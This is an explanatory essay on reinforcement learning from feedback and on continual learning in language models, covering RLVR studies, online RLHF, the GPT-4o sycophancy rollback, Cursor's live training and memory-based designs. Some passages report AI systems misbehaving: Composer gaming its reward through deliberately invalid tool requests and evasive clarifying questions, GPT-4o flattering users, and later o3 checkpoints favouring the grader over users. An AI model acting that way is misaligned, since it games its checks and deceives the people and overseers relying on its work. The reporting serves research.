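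However, the model usually needs some earlier training on combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen two-part problems in supervised training learned to solve problems of three to five parts through reinforcement learning. A model that knew the separate skills but had seen no combinations didn't improve at all, which conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar contrast on chains of four string functions. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy was still below 3% after 80 million tokens. Supervised practice on combinations raised it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. Together, these two stages used half as many tokens as reinforcement learning alone.

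Combining skills is also easier in some subjects than in others. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed at problems that needed both. The programming model in *RL Grokking Recipe* did combine its skills, perhaps because pieces of a simulation are easier to fit together than steps of an argument. In both studies, models scored close to zero on problems that required a qualitatively new kind of solution.

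### What the model can do at the start

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* makes the clearest claim to have extended the range of real mathematics problems a model can solve. Its method sorts problems by how many attempts the model needs, then picks ten that the model first solves after slightly more than 32 attempts and ten just beyond its reach at 256 attempts. A teacher writes out solutions to these problems, and the model is trained on them before reinforcement learning. The study repeated this for three rounds on each of five models and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

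With 256 attempts, average scores rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while plain RLVR lowered them by 0.5 points. Across the five models, the trained versions solved 226 of the 538 cases that the starting versions had not solved, but no longer solved 38 that the starting versions had.

The average for plain RLVR hides enormous differences between models. These are the changes in the 256-attempt score, in percentage points, averaged over the three tests:

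| Starting model | Plain RLVR | Curriculum with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +14.2 | +17.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.0 | +11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −14.9 | +7.0 |

A researcher who tested only Qwen3-8B would conclude that plain RLVR greatly widens the range of problems a model can solve, while one who tested only Llama would conclude the opposite. Differences in the choice of model could explain much of the published disagreement.

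The size of the gains is uncertain for two reasons. The study compared only the starting model, plain RLVR and the full curriculum, so it can't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the reinforcement learning that followed. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved 23% of AIME 2024 and 12% of AIME 2025 with 256 attempts, whereas Zhang and colleagues got 68% from its base version on four years of AIME problems, including these two. A tight limit on answer length or a strict answer format could explain the gap. If so, the starting model could already work out some of the "unsolved" problems but not finish or present its answers properly, and training may have fixed that.

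The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Short training runs make the model more reliable on problems that the base model could already solve occasionally. The evidence that training goes beyond the base model comes from long or carefully staged runs on problems that the base model almost never solves but whose parts it knows. None of these studies trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters, so they provide little direct evidence about the much larger systems behind the mathematical discoveries of 2026.

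### What carries over to human feedback

The negative findings should mostly carry over to RLHF because the update rule is the same. Yue and colleagues generated 1,024 answers per step, eight for each of 128 prompts, so InstructGPT's whole run of 256,000 answers corresponds to 250 of their steps. At that length, RLVR mainly made the base model's existing successes more common, even with a reliable checker. InstructGPT's noisier reward is unlikely to have done better.

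The positive findings show that reward can build new combinations of skills in a language model, so RLHF might do the same. But they depend on a reward signal that stays accurate for thousands of steps. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) points out that RLVR works only where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and competitive programming. Programs can't check much of what people use RLHF for, such as tone, tact and the quality of a summary.

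*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on tasks that combine skills also improved the separate skills, but training on the separate skills might not be enough for the combined tasks. Feedback on short, single requests would therefore be a poor way to teach a model to carry out long projects.

Human feedback has an advantage when every answer in a group is wrong, because a person can still give partial credit. Wen and colleagues suggest it could also help where flawed reasoning keeps producing correct answers. That would require raters who can spot the flaw, but raters in earlier experiments often accepted wrong answers that looked convincing.

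### Longer training and reward-seeking

A checker grades answers the same way throughout training, but a model can still learn to pass it without working through the problem. In one long run by Du and colleagues, the average response to a training problem shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to give only the final answer. It still wrote out full solutions to problems outside the training set.

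Longer training may also make a model more inclined to aim at the reward itself. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. This result comes from a single run, and it shows a change in the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities, so a test that counts only solved problems would not detect it.

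*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why such traits spread. It predicts that, for a given amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *ProRL* also uses varied training to widen the range of problems a model can solve, so developers who broaden training to add skills may also get more reward-seeking.

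## Whether feedback training is a batch step or continuing learning

Developers can get more out of feedback by training for longer or by continuing to collect it while people use the model. RLHF, as usually described, does not include the second. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, RLHF happens "in big chunks before deployment", and telling a model in a chat that it did well has no effect on its weights.

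That description makes three claims: the training happens before release, it happens in large chunks, and a user's reaction doesn't change the weights immediately. Any one of these can be false while the others are true. If a company retrained its chatbot once a year on users' ratings, for example, only the first claim would be false.

The first claim also depends on what counts as a release. It is trivially true of a single version, whose weights exist before anyone uses them, but it can be false of a product like ChatGPT, which keeps its name while its weights change.

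### Three meanings of "online"

Researchers use the word "online" for three different arrangements.

| Meaning | Who or what judges the new answers | What changes as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sampling | A fixed reward model | The language model in training |
| Repeated rounds | Paid raters | The reward model, then the next version of the language model |
| Live updates | The product's users | The version those users get next |

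InstructGPT's reinforcement learning was online only in the first sense. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, uses "Online-RLHF" for the second sense. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) also use "online" in the second sense, but note that this is unconventional because they train a new model each round instead of continuing with the same one.

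The word "deploy" is just as ambiguous. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a cycle that starts with deploying an agent to interact with people. In the experiment, the researchers prompted participants to ask for various kinds of towers, and they ran the cycle only twice.

### Human judgements during a run

An early OpenAI project came close to making RLHF continuous. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 on two million of its own answers while people kept judging its latest output. They trained the reward model once before the run and 19 more times during it. Before the model could generate answer number $n$, the labellers had to have supplied

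$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{T}\right)^2\right)$$

labels, where $N_0$ is the number collected at the start, $N$ the final total and $T$ the two million answers. If the labellers fell behind, training paused. Halfway through the run, the formula requires 75% of the labels beyond the initial set, so most of the human judgement came early.

The fresh labels were meant to keep the reward model accurate as the language model's answers changed. On the simple tasks of continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, people liked the results equally well whether the labels were collected during training or all at the start. On summaries, people preferred the model trained with fresh labels 64% of the time for Reddit posts, according to the results table (the introduction gives 71%), and 65% of the time for news articles. The size of this advantage is uncertain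 because, as Ziegler and colleagues warned, training runs vary considerably and repeating them with human labellers is expensive.

The researchers still decided against collecting data this way in future. Labelling, reward-model training and reinforcement learning ran together, so a bug in one broke all three, and they often had to switch to a fixed dataset to find it. Quality control was also difficult because by the time checks identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices.

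Poor quality control can teach a model to copy its source. The summarization model trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked mainly for copying because it was quick, and they say the online set-up made this harder to catch.

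In another run, a bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model still wrote fluent text, but training now pushed it toward the lowest ratings. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out after the run had finished. Labellers rated the output throughout but had no way to stop the training.

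Ziegler and colleagues proposed training in batches as a compromise. Researchers would collect judgements of the current language model's answers, train the reward model on them, freeze it while the language model trains, and then start again with new answers.

### Weekly rounds

Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, followed much the same plan on a roughly weekly schedule. In each round, crowdworkers compared answers from the best models so far. The researchers added these comparisons to the earlier ones and trained new reward models and language models on all of them. They mainly carried over data, rather than weights, from one week to the next.

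New comparisons were useful because reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had few training examples. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between early models' answers, but only 67% between the latest models' answers, which were better and so harder to tell apart.

To test whether the new data caused the improvement, Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter models with the same settings, each on about 44,000 comparisons. The first model's comparisons all came from the early models. The second model's were split evenly among the early models, models whose answers a reward model had filtered, and the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mix.

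Meta's Llama chat models also went through several rounds. *Llama 2* (2023) describes weekly batches of annotations, more than a million comparisons in total, and five successive RLHF versions. The third version trained only on answers sampled from the second, and Meta's researchers noticed from reading its outputs that it had become worse at writing rhyming poems. They then added the best answers from all earlier versions and say this fixed the problem, but they give no figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds, with new preference data in each and more complex prompts as the model improved.

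RLHF hasn't been a single step for years. According to Lambert, leading models now go through many rounds, although some recent recipes instead train specialist models separately and merge them at the end. For Llama 2, however, annotators following written guidelines judged the answers, rather than the public. Each round is still a large batch of training, and the rounds can be completed before a release.

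### User ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

ChatGPT's users have influenced its training more directly. OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. Over the following year, it made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). The April 25, 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

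The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but OpenAI didn't isolate their effect. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

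OpenAI's tests had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the rollout on a Friday, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

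This episode is a clear exception to the claim that feedback training happens before release, because ratings from a product's users helped change it. It fits the other two claims, since the ratings went into a large training run and clicking a thumb didn't immediately change any weights. The rollback also depended on updating in chunks, which left OpenAI a complete earlier version with known behaviour to return to.

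### New weights every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains much more often. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company releases a new version, records which suggestions people accept, and uses that data for the next update. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The researchers call this unusual because most providers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' judgements and release new models every few months.

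They illustrate the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15.

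C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates the new Tab model to September 2025. The model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Assuming users did similar work, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected. The training mostly changed when the model makes a suggestion, which is useful but isn't evidence of a new programming skill.

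Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the announcement to March 2026. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL* says Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the weights and runs a set of tests before release. In a comparison on live users, Composer's code survived in people's projects 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster.

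Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it handled the data or calculated the reward.

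They argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done. That seems right for broken code, which people notice quickly. Code staying in a project is also a tougher test than a user's thumbs-up. The argument is less convincing for flattery, since GPT-4o's early users liked the flawed update.

Neither Cursor system fits the narrow definition of RLHF neatly. Tab learns from acceptances and rejections, not from comparisons between answers. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of the method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, and that needs no separate reward model. But people's reactions still supply the reward, and it would be odd to call this a batch step before release. Even so, a user's reaction takes hours to have any effect, and then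 has only a tiny influence on an update that everyone shares.

### Learning from replies

Two research projects from 2026 shorten the delay further by learning from what users write next. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of someone who asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only YES or NO. The method shows the model this complaint and recalculates the probability of every token in its original answer. For token $y_i$, the training signal is

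$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ the user's reply and $y_{<i}$ the earlier part of the answer. If the complaint lowers a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.06, the signal is −2.3, and training makes that token less likely next time. An unrelated reply barely changes the probabilities, so it has little effect on the weights.

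The live version of the method updates the model after each reply, which directly contradicts the third claim, but the live tests used simulated users. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time, as judged by another model. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its behaviour. In a longer test, a model learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

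The evidence from real people comes from 14,000 logged conversations, which the researchers used as a fixed dataset. Training on them raised Qwen3-8B's score on a chat benchmark from 49.3 to 51.9, with small gains on other tests. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on chat, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult mathematics and programming prompts. These results support learning from users' replies, but this experiment didn't test learning from those replies as they arrived.

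The method also relies on the model's ability to correct itself after reading a complaint. A single update therefore mostly teaches the model to make the same correction without being prompted. But a reply can contain information that a ranking doesn't, such as the right answer or the reason a program failed.

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on users' replies, in groups of 16 samples, while it continued to serve users. A judge model scored each action based on what happened next and, if the reply contained a useful correction, turned that correction into a hint for training. The researchers simulated a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. They counted how many sessions the agent needed before its first response met a user's preference three times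 in a row, and compared training with two systems that store notes without changing the weights.

| Method | Sessions, each user separately | Sessions, three users together |
|---|---|---|
| Training on replies | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| Stored notes (Mem0) | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| Stored notes (Cognee) | 15.1 | 14.9 |

For a single user, changing the weights was no faster than keeping notes. It had an advantage only when three users shared a model, perhaps because their preferences were related, as Wang and colleagues suggest. Each preference was also simple enough to request in one sentence of a prompt. The student disliked bold text and numbered lists, the assistant wanted responses of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted phrases such as "well done!"

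### Why developers wait

One reason not to update a model after every reply, even if it is possible, is that a single reaction contains very little information. Suppose users approve of one version's answers 52% of the time and another's 50% of the time. By the standard calculation, a test needs about 9,800 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Jackson and colleagues likewise found Composer's training signal noisy enough to need large batches. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so it can fill a large batch quickly, but most products can't.

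Cost is also a problem with paid raters. Lambert names two main challenges with preference data. Collecting it is expensive and complex, and it should come from the model being trained, which means paying for new judgements whenever the model changes.

Users provide feedback for free, but they haven't agreed to follow any guidelines, and some are hostile. Transformer gives the example of people teaching a model to be racist. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself tell a sincere correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. The rapid reversal in their experiment is useful when someone changes their mind, but it would also help an attacker. If users share the same model weights, one group's feedback could affect everyone. Training in batches lets developers filter the data before the model learns from it.

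Batches also make it easier to mix in older material, as Meta did after the problem with rhymes, so that the model doesn't lose earlier skills. And they leave time for testing. OpenAI took about two days after the full rollout to recognise GPT-4o's sycophancy. On a five-hour schedule, up to nine more versions could have gone out in that time, each trained partly on people's reactions to a flawed model. Cursor tests every version, but automatic tests catch only the problems that someone has thought to measure.

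Fast training schedules also favour quick feedback. Composer's users usually react within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours between replies, which would make feedback rarer and more informative. Some feedback would come too late for a five-hour training cycle, as when a person enjoys flattering advice today but regrets following it a month later.

### What RLHF itself requires

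Developers can maximise the RLHF objective before a release, after one, or both. Training only before release is therefore a scheduling choice, and OpenAI has already departed from that schedule with the GPT-4o update.

Feedback training happens in large chunks partly because a reward model needs a couple of thousand comparisons to be useful, judging by Gao and colleagues' experiments. But a popular product could collect that many in minutes, so the method doesn't require waiting months between major releases. Those gaps come mostly from testing, cost and caution.

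The claim that a user's reaction doesn't change the weights at once comes closest to describing RLHF itself, because in the strict form of the method, a new comparison first has to change the reward model, and the language model then has to train against the new scores. Learning directly from acceptances or replies removes the reward model step, so a developer can update as often as the data and the risks allow.

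Frequent updates aren't the same as continual learning, which means accumulating lasting knowledge and skill. Tab mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, and the agents with simulated users learned tone, length and format.

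## Whether deployed models should be expected to learn little

Even if RLHF is a batch step before release and adds few abilities, it doesn't follow that released models will learn little. A released model could improve through further RLHF, through other training that updates its weights, or through information in its prompt, including stored notes. Because the two premises concern only RLHF, the conclusion also requires assuming that no other method will update the weights after release, and that context and notes can't substitute for such updates.

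Whether RLHF can add abilities also matters here only if a developer keeps running feedback training on a live product, as Cursor does with its code editor. A model whose weights are frozen at release gets no further training, however much or little RLHF taught it before then.

The meaning of "little" is also unclear. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving for as long as it exists. By that standard, remembering that a customer prefers German is a small amount of learning, while becoming a better negotiator over six months is a large amount. A frozen model with access to saved notes can easily do the first, so the disagreement is mostly about the second.

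### Learning on the job

In a well-known June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he interviews AI researchers, Dwarkesh Patel argued that deployed models learn little. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools that used language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, and they stayed at five. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they noticed what worked with the audience and got better.

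Patel did see models improve within a session. After he had rewritten several of a model's paragraphs, its next suggestions were good, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Summaries didn't fully solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an optimisation it had worked out with him because the summary of the earlier session left out the reason for it.

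He compares this to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. One student tries to play, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next beginner reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. No instructions would be good enough to make this work.

The comparison is convincing for skills that a model lacks, but less so for Patel's own examples. A model that can already edit a transcript may only need to know how he likes it edited, and text can convey much of that. Replying to the essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that ordinary fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would solve the podcasting problems, but that nobody had yet packaged this as an easy feature.

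Greenblatt also disputed Patel's view that reinforcement learning is unlike the way people learn. A person at work notices that something went well or badly and adjusts, which is roughly what a reinforcement learning update does. He thinks AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each experience, but that these are differences of degree. But he expects the gap in efficiency to last. He estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a lifetime and that training runs would soon use 10<sup>27</sup>, over 3,000 times as many. If models could learn as efficiently as people with that much computation, they would already be far beyond human ability.

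Patel never expected the limitation to be permanent. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied with even odds by the end of 2028, arguing that AI would by then be speeding up AI research. In that scenario, developers fine-tune models on data from real work every week, and later every day. Cursor has since updated models more often than that, though only for narrow products.

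In another essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies were buying practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that this would make little sense if models would soon pick up such skills on the job. But a company might reasonably pay for a skill it can sell this year, even if it expects the investment to be obsolete in three years.

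### Why new learning overwrites old

The best-known technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as its weights adapt to new material. Transformer reports that researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and that some evidence suggests larger language models forget more.

A network with only two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose an old task requires $w_1 = 1$ and a new one requires $w_1 + w_2 = 3$. The network starts at $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, and trains only on the new task, with the loss

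$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 3)^2$$

The slope of this loss is the same for both weights, so training raises them equally and stops at $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 1$. The network can now do the new task but not the old one. Setting $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 2$ would have solved both tasks, so the network had enough capacity, but the new task's loss included no penalty for getting worse at the old one.

Training on both tasks together, or freezing $w_1$ and training only $w_2$, leads to the solution that satisfies both. The second approach is the idea behind low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which developers keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added ones. Transformer notes that LoRA suits small updates better than large changes in skill.

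Forgetting therefore makes learning after release harder but not impossible. OpenAI and Meta both repaired such losses by mixing older material back in, but people had to notice the loss and choose the data. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from its experience, identify the problem it faced, and learn from it without forgetting what it had already learned. No one had demonstrated a system that could do all of this.

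### Imitating a learner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that context and notes can't replace weight updates, however long the context. In his example, one network learns the video game Breakout from scratch by reinforcement learning, improving over a million steps. A second network, built like a language model, is trained to predict the first one's moves, and then its weights are frozen. Byrnes expects that the imitator, unlike the original, won't keep improving over the next ten million moves. The original improved by repeatedly changing its weights. With fixed weights, the imitator would have to reproduce that whole learning process in its activations.

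He accepts that an ideal imitator, one that could consider every possible algorithm, would eventually find the learning algorithm behind the moves, but a real imitator can only find computations that fit inside its layers. He also accepts that in-context learning can replace a few weight updates, but not years of them.

Byrnes suggests training a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, putting several textbooks on the subject in the prompt, and asking questions that go beyond the books. He predicts that the model would fail, because understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication first, and a model has only a fixed number of layers in which to build one idea on another before it must produce its next token. Nobody had run this test when he wrote.

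Critics replied that a model can write down what it works out. Each token it writes goes back into the first layer, so a long chain of reasoning can contain far more consecutive steps than the network has layers. With enough reinforcement learning, a model might learn to write explanations that it can build on later. Byrnes answered that giving the model these explanations would be like giving it another textbook, because its weights would still be unprepared for the material.

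Without the experiment, both sides are relying mostly on intuition. Byrnes also pointed to mathematicians' impression that language models hadn't come up with useful new concepts, but that impression is from early 2026 and may already be outdated.

Even if Byrnes is right, he has supported only one of the missing assumptions, that context and notes aren't enough. That is a reason to expect little from frozen models, but he gives no reason to expect models to stay frozen. He expects someone to eventually invent continual learning that works by changing weights.

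### Notes instead of weight updates

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues the opposite, that good notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write a few short memories to include in every later prompt, and longer documentation to look up when needed.

The essay estimates how long a model could keep adding memories to its prompt. Suppose a prompt holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, it fills the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can take over the notes and condense them. If the model needed to add only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

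According to the essay, notes currently work poorly because they are hard to write. The model has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself will lack. It also has to recognize when a note is irrelevant, and the author found that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, kept bringing up irrelevant ones. The essay proposes training models for this skill, though the author hasn't tried it. The model would do a task and write notes, then fresh copies would use them, mostly on similar tasks but about a tenth of the time on unrelated ones. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, minus a penalty for length.

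Notes worked well in the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Tablan and colleagues, but those notes recorded preferences and procedures that fit in a few sentences. *Prosaic Continual Learning* itself concedes that real gains in intelligence would come only with the next model, and those gains are most of what Patel and Byrnes care about. This limit may not matter to a company that just wants an assistant to know its files and customs.

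Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* adds that even very long prompts have limits, and that it is hard to find the right detail among millions of tokens. Knoche suspects that in-context learning mostly recombines ideas a model already has, while changing the weights could create new ones.

### Two forecasts from Anthropic

People at Anthropic have been more optimistic than Patel. In August 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had "some evidence" that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Transformer reported both remarks.

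Amodei gave no date, so events can't yet contradict him. Douglas's forecast was for 2026, and it looks doubtful. In August 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still treated the technology as something to come, and Patel repeated his comparison to an endless queue of beginner saxophonists. Cursor was updating shared weights from live use by then, but its results fell far short of learning a job. Douglas could still be right, since his forecast covers the whole of 2026 and "satisfying" has no agreed test.

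In a February 2026 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, Amodei also questioned whether continual learning is needed at all, though he added that nobody knew yet. Lambert similarly thinks that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway. Amodei went on to suggest that withholding continual learning from AI systems, perhaps under a treaty, might be one way to keep them safe. Deployed models would then learn little because people had chosen to limit them, even if the technology allowed more.

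### Designs that update their own weights

Some researchers are trying to build the updating into the network. Google's Titans, which appeared on the last day of 2024, adds a small memory network to a language model. As Knoche explains, the memory network changes its own weights while the model reads. From each piece of text the model computes a cue $k_t$ and something to recall, $v_t$. If $m$ stands for the memory's weights and $f_m(k)$ for what it recalls when given a cue, the update is roughly

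$$s_t = a\,s_{t-1} - b\,\nabla_m \lVert f_{m}(k_t) - v_t\rVert^2, \qquad m_t = (1-c)\,m_{t-1} + s_t$$

The gradient is large when the memory recalls the wrong thing, so surprising text changes the weights a lot and familiar text hardly changes them. The number $a$ carries some of the recent surprise forward, $b$ sets the size of each step, and $c$ makes old memories fade. The model learns in advance how to set all three as it processes text.

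In November 2025, researchers from the same group published Nested Learning and a model based on it called Hope. An ordinary language model responds to its prompt immediately but never changes its weights in use, and no part of it updates at a speed in between. Hope has blocks of weights that update at different speeds, so that the fast ones can learn new material while the slow ones preserve what the model already knows.

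| Design | Largest version trained from scratch | Best long-text result |
|---|---|---|
| Titans | 760 million parameters, 30 billion tokens | Over 90% accuracy at 1 million tokens |
| Hope | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Over 90% accuracy at 10 million tokens |

Both long-text results come from BABILong, which tests whether a model can combine facts scattered through a huge text, and both required fine-tuning for the test. They show that weights can store what a model has just read, but not that the model gets better at anything with practice. Ordinary transformers still beat Hope at recalling details from shorter texts.

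The most relevant experiment used a Llama 3 model in which Hope's blocks replaced some of the frozen ones, after further training on 15 billion tokens. The model had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, from material in its prompt. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost much of its Manchu when it was given Kalamang. With three levels of updating memory, it translated nearly as well as if it had studied only one language. This is better evidence of learning than finding facts in a long text, but a deployed model would have to learn many more things in sequence than two languages.

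Ali Behrouz, Nested Learning's lead author, said he doubted that his results were enough to achieve continual learning. Liu told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

Giving every user different weights would also be expensive, because data centres normally save money by loading one set of weights and using it for thousands of requests at once. Patel estimates on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a model like DeepSeek-V3 runs efficiently only with more than about 2,400 requests at a time, and that a single user with private weights might need over 100 times as much computation per request. A large company could send enough requests to make its own version worth running, but most individuals couldn't, so their models are more likely to learn through notes, small sets of added weights or updates that everyone shares.

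### Facts, trends and chains of tasks

A July 2026 study from Berkeley, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), compared several of these approaches directly. The researchers gave eight methods a series of stages to learn from, mostly using Qwen3-8B, and tested the model on every stage after each update. If $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on stage $j$ after learning from stage $i$, and there are $K$ stages, two averages summarise the results:

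$$\text{backward} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(R_{K,k} - R_{k,k}), \qquad \text{forward} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=2}^{K}(R_{k-1,k} - R_{0,k})$$

The backward average is negative if the model forgets. The forward average compares the model's score on each stage, just before it trains on that stage, with the original model's score. It is positive if earlier stages help with later ones, which is closer to what people mean by growing competence.

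Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, don't change the model's weights and instead rewrite its instructions or a playbook of advice. SDFT trains on new material while keeping the model close to its previous version. GRPO is the reinforcement learning method used in much of the work on RLVR, and here it rewards correct answers.

| What changed | What went well | What went badly |
|---|---|---|
| The subject, from software tools to finance to biology | SDFT finished at or above its starting score in all three | GEPA gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it |
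| Facts in Wikipedia, month by month | GRPO gained 1.6 points on average on changed facts, and 6.2 at best | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| How company reports relate to later share prices | SDFT reached about 62% on later years, from roughly 50% | GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on later years |
| A Gmail account, through the agent's own actions | ACE's playbook raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5% | Every method was close to failing at ten steps |

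No method was good at everything. SDFT preserved skills when the subject changed, but damaged the model's knowledge when facts changed. GRPO did better with new facts, where the reward was clear, but did badly on share prices, where a sound judgement often turns out wrong by luck. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 because the optimiser was never tested on them.

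The study concludes that prompt-based methods are insufficient in most of these settings. That is fair for the methods it tested, but they kept everything in one set of instructions or one playbook. None could search a large store of notes, which is what *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes. A model that could look up the current Wikipedia article wouldn't need to memorise the change. The model tested was also small and wasn't using step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers warn that larger models might behave differently.

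The share-price result is also less solid than it looks. The data ended in 2020, so fewer later years were left to test on as training went on, and the highest scores come from the end. The Gmail result is probably the most relevant to products, because the model's own earlier actions created the situation it had to deal with. In that test, a frozen model with a playbook improved. A smaller model also improved, from 0% to 40% on three-step chains, but it was trained on a stronger agent's successes rather than its own experience.

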